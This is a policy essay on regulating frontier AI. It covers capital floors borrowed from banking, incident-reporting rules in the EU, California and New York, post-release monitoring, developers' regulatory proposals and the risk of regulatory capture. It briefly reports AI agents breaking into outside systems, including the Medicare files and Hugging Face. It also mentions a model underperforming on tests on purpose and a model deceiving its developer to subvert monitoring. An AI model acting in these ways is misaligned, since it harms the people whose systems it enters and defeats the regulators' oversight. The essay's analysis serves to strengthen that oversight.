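Banking regulators have already tried letting companies calculate their own risk while officials check the work. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the older method, regulators fixed the amount for each broad type of loan. International rules known as Basel II, which took effect in the late 2000s, allowed a bank to estimate the risk with its own models once its supervisor had approved them.

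In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks as they moved in stages from fixed rules to their own models. Because some loans came under the models while others were still under the fixed rules, the economists could compare the two groups using records of individual loans.

The share of borrowers who failed to repay (the default rate) was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. Loans made under the banks' own models also had higher default and loss rates than loans under the fixed rules, yet they required less capital.

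A recession wouldn't explain that difference between the two groups, since it could make anyone's forecasts look optimistic. *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their models, which doesn't fit well with honest error. The banks seem to have known these loans were riskier and priced them accordingly, while giving the regulator a lower estimate of the risk. Large banks benefited most, because their capital requirements fell and they took business from smaller banks that had kept the fixed rules.

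The study covers only one country and one kind of lending, but it is careful, and the *Journal of Finance* published it in 2022. It gives reason to doubt that a supervisor's approval keeps self-assessments honest. German supervisors had legal powers, expert staff and full access to the banks' records. Enough borrowers also default every year to show whether a forecast was right, an advantage that AI regulators lack. If a developer understated the chance of a catastrophic attack by the same proportion, decades might pass without any evidence of the error.

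### What a floor would look like for AI

Bank regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from its own calculation. In 2017, the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors, agreed on reforms that require a bank using its own models to also calculate its total risk by the standard method. If its own total is less than 72.5% of the standard one, the bank must use the 72.5% figure, called the output floor.

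Suppose a bank has lent €100 billion, and the standard method counts all of it as risk-weighted assets, the total on which the capital requirement depends. At a requirement of 8%, the bank needs €8 billion of capital. Its own models put risk-weighted assets at only €50 billion, which would reduce the requirement to €4 billion. With the floor:

minimum capital = 8% × (72.5% × €100 billion) = €5.8 billion

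The bank still saves €2.2 billion by using its models, so it has a reason to build good ones. But a more optimistic model wouldn't save it any more, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the bank's estimate is wrong.

A floor for AI would need an official measure of danger, crude but independent of the developer's judgement, and a limit on how far below it the developer's own assessment could go. A regulator couldn't require 72.5% of a safeguard, so it could set the limit in levels instead. It might define four levels of safeguards, from basic filters at level 1 to a ban on public release at level 4, and run its own short set of secret tests on each new model. If the tests put a model at level 3 and the developer's longer assessment put it at level 1, the developer could go down to level 2 but would need the regulator's written agreement to go lower. If the developer's assessment was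 higher than the official one, the higher level would apply.

The EU's presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk is loosely similar to this, since a developer can't avoid it just by disagreeing. But it determines which developers have duties, not how strong their safeguards must be. Test scores would make a better floor than compute, though a model that performed badly on purpose would lower its own floor. As a simple backstop, the regulator could presume that each new model is at least as dangerous as the developer's previous one until the regulator accepts evidence that it isn't.

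Floors would require unnecessary safeguards for some harmless models, and a developer would gain nothing from safety improvements that the floor didn't recognise. Banks face the same problem, because a floor based on broad categories can require as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one. Behn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity.

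Regulators also wouldn't need to find the scientifically correct level before starting. The 72.5% figure was a compromise between countries that wanted a stricter floor and those that wanted a looser one. An AI regulator would have less data to argue from, so it should expect to set its first floor badly. It should publish its reasons so that others can point out the mistakes.

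## Monitoring models after release

A regulator that expects to make mistakes in setting its first floor or threshold needs a way to find them, and much of the evidence appears only once people are using the model. Testers can check only for the misuses they have thought of, and new tools or more computing power per answer can make a model more capable after release. Nobody can tell whether a forecast of harm was accurate until there are events to compare it with.

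Catastrophes are too rare for that comparison, but smaller incidents are more informative. If a developer forecast that its agents would break into outside systems about twice a year, and they did so seven times in one year, the forecast would look much too low. If the true average were two, seven or more break-ins would happen in only about one year in 220. But the regulator can check the forecast only if it hears about the break-ins.

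### What developers must report

Georgetown University's CSET explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the Code of Practice's reporting deadlines, which depend on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, however long ago the harm happened.

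The first report covers the basic facts, including the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must add to it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the final report, the developer must analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed, and describe any near misses that seem connected.

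Much of this evidence may have disappeared by the time anyone notices an incident, so the Code expects developers to keep records beforehand. Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle to European rules on data breaches but warns that it may not hold in practice. A company that fears a lawsuit may still report as little as it can.

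California and New York define a "critical safety incident" almost identically, and both definitions are much narrower than the EU's. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model. New York's final text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats these definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

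| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, and some deception by a model | The same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
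| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent warnings go to the police or another suitable authority |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish incident reports | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2028 |

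Under the EU's Code, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights within five days. Under the two state laws, the theft isn't a critical safety incident unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The whistleblower chapter of California's law uses a slightly broader definition, which also includes theft that causes property damage.

A model's deception of its developer can count as an incident even if no one is injured. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, involve subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether this has happened, because it has the records.

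The narrow definition has already excluded most of what people would call AI incidents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers, or a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for the governor replied that the law was designed to be updated.

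There is a case for a high reporting threshold, since SB 53 is about catastrophes and an emergency office would soon stop reading reports if it received one every time a chatbot gave bad advice. But the break-ins that the law leaves out are the kind of smaller event that could reveal a bad forecast. The Carnegie report on SB 53 concludes that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

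Outsiders can't easily tell what officials have received so far. California's reporting duty began in January 2026, but the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the entry showed nothing filed. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what the EU's AI Office receives, and New York's reporting duty hasn't started. A low total in California's first summary might mean that little went wrong, or only that few events met the definition of an incident.

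New York will also require summaries of internal-use risk like those that large developers already send to California. The summaries are usually due every three months. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a developer in California can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office must agree to any change.

### The evidence that developers hold

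Developers of closed models keep records of how people use their models, including which requests their filters blocked, which accounts they banned and how much customers used each model. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. Its examples of how to do this include collecting user feedback, watching public forums, studying known malware and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must consider these methods, but they choose which combination to use.

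Some companies publish threat reports about misuse they have found. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models. Such reports can warn possible victims and show regulators a way of causing harm that nobody had tested. Not all companies do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that Meta published quarterly reports about abuse of its social platforms but none about its frontier models. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, though the institute found the details of the arrangement unclear.

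A threat report covers the cases that a developer caught and chose to describe. A regulator can't see how many the developer missed, so it can't easily interpret the number of bans. Suppose a developer bans 40 accounts for seeking help with cyberattacks in one quarter and 80 in the next. If it caught 20% of such accounts in the first quarter and 40% in the second, there were 200 in both quarters, and bans doubled only because detection improved.

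The regulator could estimate the detection rate itself by opening accounts and imitating misuse. If the developer banned 20 out of 50 such accounts, the detection rate would be about 40%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 55%. The regulator could then estimate from the 80 real bans that there were about 150 to 300 misusers. Skilled attackers hide better than testers, so the true number could be higher. The regulator would need legal permission for this, and the developer's abuse team should not know which accounts are fake.

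Incident reports have a similar problem, because they show how many times something went wrong but not how much the model was used. If one model causes 12 incidents in 4 billion conversations and another causes 3 in 200 million, the first has four times as many incidents, but the second has five times as many per conversation. A regulator deciding which model needs better safeguards would want both comparisons, and only the developers can supply the conversation counts.

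When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see most of the model's use either, because people can run the model on their own machines and nobody collects the logs. Regulators need little help from the developer to test a downloadable model, but the developer usually can't do much to help them monitor it.

### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

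The longer delay came before OpenAI knew, and lasted between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August it found out. For the next 10 to 40 days, until 10 September, OpenAI knew but the government may not have.

The three reporting regimes would have treated these facts quite differently if they had applied.

| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | If so, was 10 September soon enough? |
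|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if it was a "serious" cybersecurity breach | No, at least 5 days late |
| California, SB 53 | Not without catastrophic harm, an injury or qualifying deception | Depends on the date in August |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not without catastrophic harm, an injury or qualifying deception | No, at least 7 days late |

New York's 72-hour deadline would probably never have started for a breach like this, though it looks the strictest. The Code covers more, but the developer would still be the first to decide whether the breach was serious. None of the three regimes requires developers to report to the Australian government. The reports go to officials in Europe, California and New York, who may or may not pass them on.

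A shorter deadline couldn't have removed the first and longer delay. That would have required OpenAI to notice sooner what its agent had done, or the operators of the Medicare system to notice the intrusion and trace it to OpenAI. A regulator could require developers to review the records of agents that connect to outside systems within, say, seven days. Having people read every record would be expensive, but an automatic search for connections to government addresses would cost much less.

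The hearing let elected politicians question the company in public, which a confidential report to an emergency office would not have done. But it came 110 days after the event, and another agent opening files in the same way could have continued throughout that time.

### Evidence from outside the company

Victims sometimes learn of an attack by an AI agent before the agent's developer does. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. But a victim usually sees commands and network addresses, which may not show that an AI agent is responsible or which company's agent it is. Linking the July attack to OpenAI's testing required OpenAI's records.

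In California, members of the public can report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (CalMatters, 2025). The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. This probably saves a lot of time, since many public reports will be mistaken, but it also gives the least attention to the reports that developers haven't shaped.

National cyber agencies are better placed than single victims to recognise automated attacks because they hear about many attacks. An agency that sees the same unusual method in ten break-ins within an hour has good reason to suspect automation. European law already requires operators of many essential services to report significant breaches to national authorities, so governments receive some of this evidence without any AI law. Cyber agencies will learn much less about biological misuse because its early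 stages may leave no victim or damaged system.

Employees can reveal what a company knows but hasn't reported. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

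These protections are fairly strong but cover only a small group. An engineer who works on billing and notices suspicious use would probably not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still cover a report that the company had broken SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. It also finds that the threshold for harm is high and the consequences of a report are unclear.

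Whistleblower protection is patchier elsewhere. New York dropped whistleblower provisions from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting, as Tam describes. The lead drafters of the EU's safety chapter warned of gaps in European law and recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identifies, and warns that voluntary cooperation with UK AISI doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents.

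Independent researchers can also find problems after release. The Code requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip this for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This improves on access by invitation, but the developer still sets the criteria for selecting evaluators. The access also only lets researchers study what a model can do, and they would need usage data to study what people do with it.

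### How drug regulators find side effects

American drug regulators once depended heavily on reports from manufacturers, doctors and patients, much as AI regulators now depend on developers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still collects these reports. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks, Congress told the agency to build a system, now called Sentinel, that could also look for harm in ordinary medical records.

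Insurers and health systems keep their own data but arrange it in a common format. The FDA writes a query and sends it to all of them, for example to count how many new users of a drug were hospitalized with internal bleeding within a certain time. Each runs the query on its own computers and returns mostly totals, so patients' full records stay where they are. The drug's manufacturer doesn't have to supply anything.

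Soon after the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The reports couldn't show whether dabigatran was worse than warfarin, the older drug, partly because doctors tend to report problems with new drugs more often. When the agency used the pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of each drug, dabigatran did not appear to cause more bleeding. A regulator with only the reports might have restricted a drug that was no more dangerous than warfarin.

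Sentinel works because an insurer pays for both the prescription and the hospital visit, so its records show that a person took the drug and what happened next. The insurer also has no reason to defend the drug. AI has no equivalent record. If an attack using an AI model disables a hospital's computers, the hospital knows about the failure and the developer knows what its model did, but nothing automatically connects the two.

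A regulator could monitor released models by asking developers to search their own logs. Suppose a cyber agency has the times and network addresses of 30 unexplained break-ins. It could ask every large developer whether any of the developer's agents connected to those addresses at those times. Developers would return only the matches, so officials wouldn't need to read millions of private conversations. A query like this might have connected OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face sooner. Such queries would work less well when an agent's commands run on a customer's computer, because the developer may then see the commands but not the connections.

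Unlike an insurer, a developer has a reason to return an incomplete answer. The regulator could test for this by using its own accounts to have an agent connect to one of the listed addresses at a recorded time. A developer that searched thoroughly and reported honestly would include that connection, and one that left it out would have to explain why.

### Moving a threshold after an incident

The Code comes closest to linking incidents with thresholds. For each model, a developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Grounds for updating the report can include one of these conditions occurring, or a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. A developer may also have to reassess its whole safety framework, including its thresholds, after incidents that suggest an unacceptable risk. Because incidents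 involving similar models count, a break-in by one company's agent could require its competitors to look at their own frameworks. Developers must also allow a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been.

The developer decides whether an incident undermines its framework and, if so, what the new threshold should be. The AI Office receives the revised framework within five business days, with a log of what changed and why. It can object, and can use its powers under the AI Act against a particular model, but the Code doesn't provide for it to write the new threshold.

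SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe what would trigger an update, and the developer must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. California's yearly review concerns which models and companies the law covers, so it could recommend a different compute threshold but not a different capability threshold. In New York, the new office can recommend changes to the law in its yearly report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) says the office may also require more information after a critical incident. In both states, changing a developer's capability threshold would take a new law or the developer's agreement.

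After an incident, a regulator with its own threshold would need to investigate before changing it. Suppose the regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that takes over a test network in at least half its attempts. A model that succeeded in only 30% of attempts then breaks into a real hospital's network. The investigators might find that a customer had given the model a tool that the testers hadn't. If the model scores 55% when retested with the tool, the threshold may be fine and the test needs changing. If it still scores 30%, a model below the threshold has proved capable of serious damage, and the regulator should consider lowering the threshold. If the attack succeeded because someone had switched off a filter by mistake, the first step is to fix the filter.

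The investigators couldn't choose between these explanations without the developer's logs, which might take weeks to read. In the meantime, the law could let the regulator lower the threshold to 30% for 90 days. Developers would reasonably object that one break-in is weak evidence for restricting every model with a similar score. The temporary limit should therefore lapse unless the regulator publishes its findings and argues for keeping it.

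## Developers' proposals and their offers of expertise

In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI in the United States. All three want an outside body to test the most capable models and expect developers to help it. They differ most over whether anyone besides the developer could stop a release.

### Three plans

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June. Khan's (2026) close reading of the plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders the same week. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the centre has enough staff and equipment, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk and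 recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

Altman made the same case in person. ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* reports that he also planned to request more funding for government testing. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and federal requirements that slowed its releases could have hurt its profits.

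The deadlines in OpenAI's plan are a weakness, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish an evaluation in time, even if CAISI lacked the staff or computers to do so. The FDA also works to deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines it approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. But a drug can't go on sale just because the FDA misses a deadline, whereas a model could be released under OpenAI's plan. A developer whose model was doing badly might therefore gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly.

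Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in the same month. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include some well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses. Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

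Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. In a June essay, its chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed basing their regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. TechCentral describes his proposal as a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

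Anthropic's framework is more cautious than that comparison suggests. It lists several ways to give an agency this power and several ways to limit it. Under one limit, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If the agency's scientists concluded that a model gives beginners serious help with a biological weapon, but the developer and a well-qualified evaluator both disagreed, the agency would have no grounds to act. Anthropic also hopes a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job, which might solve this problem, but it doesn't specify whether the agency's own evaluation would then count.

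The third plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, came from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, on 14 July. He proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and test models together with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

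| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Hassabis, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The law would target the most capable models; developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The law sets compute and money thresholds, which an agency reviews yearly; developers write their own safety frameworks | The standards body |
| Who tests? | Developers, CAISI and assessors that CAISI certifies | Developers and independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
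| Who pays? | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire their compliance auditors | Developers engage evaluators, with public or pooled industry money as alternatives | Mostly the industry |
| Who can stop a release? | The developer | An agency, possibly only through a court | At first only the developer; later a model that fails can't be deployed in the United States |

None of the three plans states how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI would have developers explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", and Anthropic doesn't define "significant". The body Hassabis proposes would at least have to choose a pass mark, though he doesn't explain how it would do so.

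The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on the same risks once there is a comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. If California adopted the baseline standards and compulsory testing that its governor's advisers recommended, a weaker federal law could override them under OpenAI's proposal.

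### Whether OpenAI changed its mind

In late August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described this as raising the industry's safety and security standards, and that one expert questioned the company's motives. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress for mandatory national rules. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

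OpenAI did change some positions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four Californian bills, including the two on verifiers and auditors, and acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before. But the September statement is close to the June plan on who can stop a release. Lehane refers readers back to that plan, which already included compulsory evaluations, and names no government power to block a model.

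The most important addition is a call for governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Such a bar could become a real government threshold, but Lehane doesn't specify who would decide that a company had reached it, and he describes OpenAI as slowing or stopping under its own framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the company's demands, but Lehane describes such a test as one OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model before using the model more widely inside the company.

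OpenAI's leaders have gone further elsewhere. TechCentral reports that Altman signalled support for Hassabis's plan in July, although its compulsory stage would give the standards body the gatekeeping role that OpenAI rejected in its June plan. Jolyen reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* that Lehane called in November for ways to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous systems. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, questioned this because OpenAI had opposed earlier regulation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A legislator could settle the matter by asking OpenAI whether it would accept a government veto over its next model.

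In September, Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reported that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of European policy, supported stricter British rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful systems, including OpenAI, but not for start-ups. In the reported comments, he didn't say who should set a threshold or whether a regulator should be able to block a release.

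### What developers offer to share

OpenAI's offer of staff is quite limited. The company asks the government to create ways for experienced AI researchers to serve "temporary tours of duty in government", alongside faster hiring and better pay. It doesn't promise to send anyone, or say whether people on a tour could keep their company shares or return to their old jobs.

OpenAI's offer to share test methods and information about threats depends on a change in the law. It wants "legal certainty" so that developers can work together on safety, including by "sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methodologies, incident learnings, and best practices". Rivals may worry that such cooperation would break competition law. In September, according to Vanguardia, Amodei asked for an exemption that would let the leading companies coordinate, and Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for one.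 OpenAI's wording covers sharing between companies, which would help a regulator only if the regulator received the information too.

The more direct offer to a regulator concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Developers would give CAISI "appropriate" measurements of their progress towards it, and certified assessors would check the measurements using CAISI's methods. The assessors could catch errors in what a developer handed over, but the word "appropriate" leaves room to argue about what it must hand over. Lehane also supports promptly notifying organisations in writing when a model has bypassed their security to access protected systems or confidential information. That would have helped the victims of the 2026 break-ins, but the notice would go to the victims rather than to a regulator.

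Anthropic proposes duties on developers, including itself, and describes evaluators' access in more detail. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and "reasonable responses to relevant questions". The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential but could publish criticism of the developer, including criticism of its conduct during the review. METR had less freedom when it investigated OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account.

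Anthropic offers less on security. Developers would tell the agency which categories of weakness their own security tests had found, and whether they had fixed the weaknesses. An official who learned only that a company had two unresolved "access control" problems couldn't tell whether a thief could reach the model's weights. The agency could ask for detailed documents about the security programme, so it would need staff who knew what to ask for.

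Hassabis offers help with writing the tests. The body would at first develop its evaluations "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and later build the ability to write secret ones independently. Developers would also help it deal with serious flaws found after release. He doesn't offer to lend staff, but expects industry money to let the body hire good people.

### Why a regulator should want the help

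A regulator that refused all of this could easily set a sensible threshold and still let through a model well above it. Suppose it requires extra safeguards for any model that takes over a test network in at least half its attempts. Its testers stop each attempt after a few hours, and the model succeeds 20% of the time. The developer knows from its own work that the model succeeds 80% of the time if it runs for two days with better tools. Without that knowledge, the regulator would not require the extra safeguards.

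A threshold set without enough information can also be too strict. A rule against releasing any model that finds unknown software flaws would keep such models from criminals, but also from companies trying to fix their software. Lehane cites a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use powerful models before attackers have wide access to them. OpenAI benefits commercially from this argument, but it is right that delay also holds back defenders.

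The June action against Anthropic shows that a one-sided account can serve officials badly. In Anthropic's version of the jailbreak that led to it, reported by TechCentral, Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic showed that less capable models from its competitors could do the same. If so, shutting down Fable 5 removed little danger, and officials needed information from developers to find that out.

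### How help turns into capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates, which can happen without bribery or even bad faith. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors.

Developers' influence over a regulator can begin with the information they provide. Suppose a regulator asks three developers what score on a biology test should trigger extra safeguards. Their best models score 60, 62 and 65, and they suggest 75, 75 and 80, each with a reasonable argument for its number. If the regulator sets the threshold at the average, about 77, none of the developers has to add safeguards to its existing models, even though none of them lied.

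Developers can also influence which questions the regulator asks. OpenAI's list of severe risks includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the only such weapons among Anthropic's four priorities are biological. Both companies could defend their choices, but an agency that copied either list would be letting a developer decide which risks it considers. Developers can influence the regulator's terms as well. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI backs Appia, a standards effort meant to create a shared technical language so that national and international institutions can trust each other's work. Shared terms would make tests easier to compare, but the people who define "adequate safeguards" would influence every threshold that used the phrase.

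Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how the industry influences policy. Experts identified agenda-setting as a means of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. The interviews describe how regulatory capture might happen but can't be used to measure how often it does.

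Those experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Other critics worry about strict rules that keep competitors out. NDTV reports that people close to the White House think the companies are lobbying to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, calls this "moat digging". TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and* similarly points out that a company with billions of dollars can afford independent testing much more easily than a small one.

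The moat argument has some force, but all three plans exempt small developers, so the burden would fall on companies just reaching the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. This is a real disadvantage, though probably small next to the cost of the computing power a new competitor would need.

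The weak-rules argument fits OpenAI's June plan better than Anthropic's, since a body that can't block anything is unlikely to hurt the companies it tests. A company that wanted only weak oversight would have little reason to propose an agency that could stop its products, as Anthropic did, though it might still care a great deal about the conditions on that power.

### People who change sides

Any regulator of frontier AI will have to hire people who have worked for developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the British government can't manage AI safety without assembling the right skills. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that many of UK AISI's technical staff, who include people from the big developers, took a pay cut to join. They sign strict non-disclosure agreements, but in private they voice worries about new systems, and many want the government to intervene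 more. They don't sound like people trying to protect their old employers, though they may still share those employers' assumptions about which tests matter.

CAISI has had less success keeping such people. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, spent four days there, too little time to bias the centre's work in a developer's favour or to teach the centre much.

Testers leaving to work for developers may matter more than developers' staff becoming testers, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now. Still, nothing in the Carnegie report on SB 53 suggests that the contributors who later joined Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping for jobs there when they worked on it.

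Research on other regulators gives mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI tester's position looks closer to the patent examiner's, because the tester may later work for the company whose product they are judging.

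### FINRA as a model

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. They fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. Its board has more public members than industry members.

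The SEC, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, which needs its approval for most rule changes. The SEC also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its penalties and can rewrite its rules. It can investigate brokers itself, so it doesn't have to rely on FINRA to tell it whether a broker is honest.

Neither the SEC nor FINRA caught the financier Allen Stanford in time. His companies sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before the SEC sued him in 2009. A review commissioned by FINRA found that its staff had received warnings since 2003 and missed chances to investigate, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell within FINRA's authority. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's examiners in Fort Worth had suspected a fraud since 1997. The SEC had public money and strong legal powers, but its enforcement staff did little with what the examiners found.

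FINRA is a better arrangement than its critics sometimes allow, but an AI version would lack two of its main strengths. The first is that FINRA has 3,000 member firms, so the average firm provides about 0.03% of the fees. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would provide 20%, and during the voluntary stage any of them could threaten to leave. The second is oversight by the SEC. Hassabis wants federal oversight but doesn't name the overseer. If CAISI got the job, it would have to supervise a much richer body and would probably rely on that body for technical advice.

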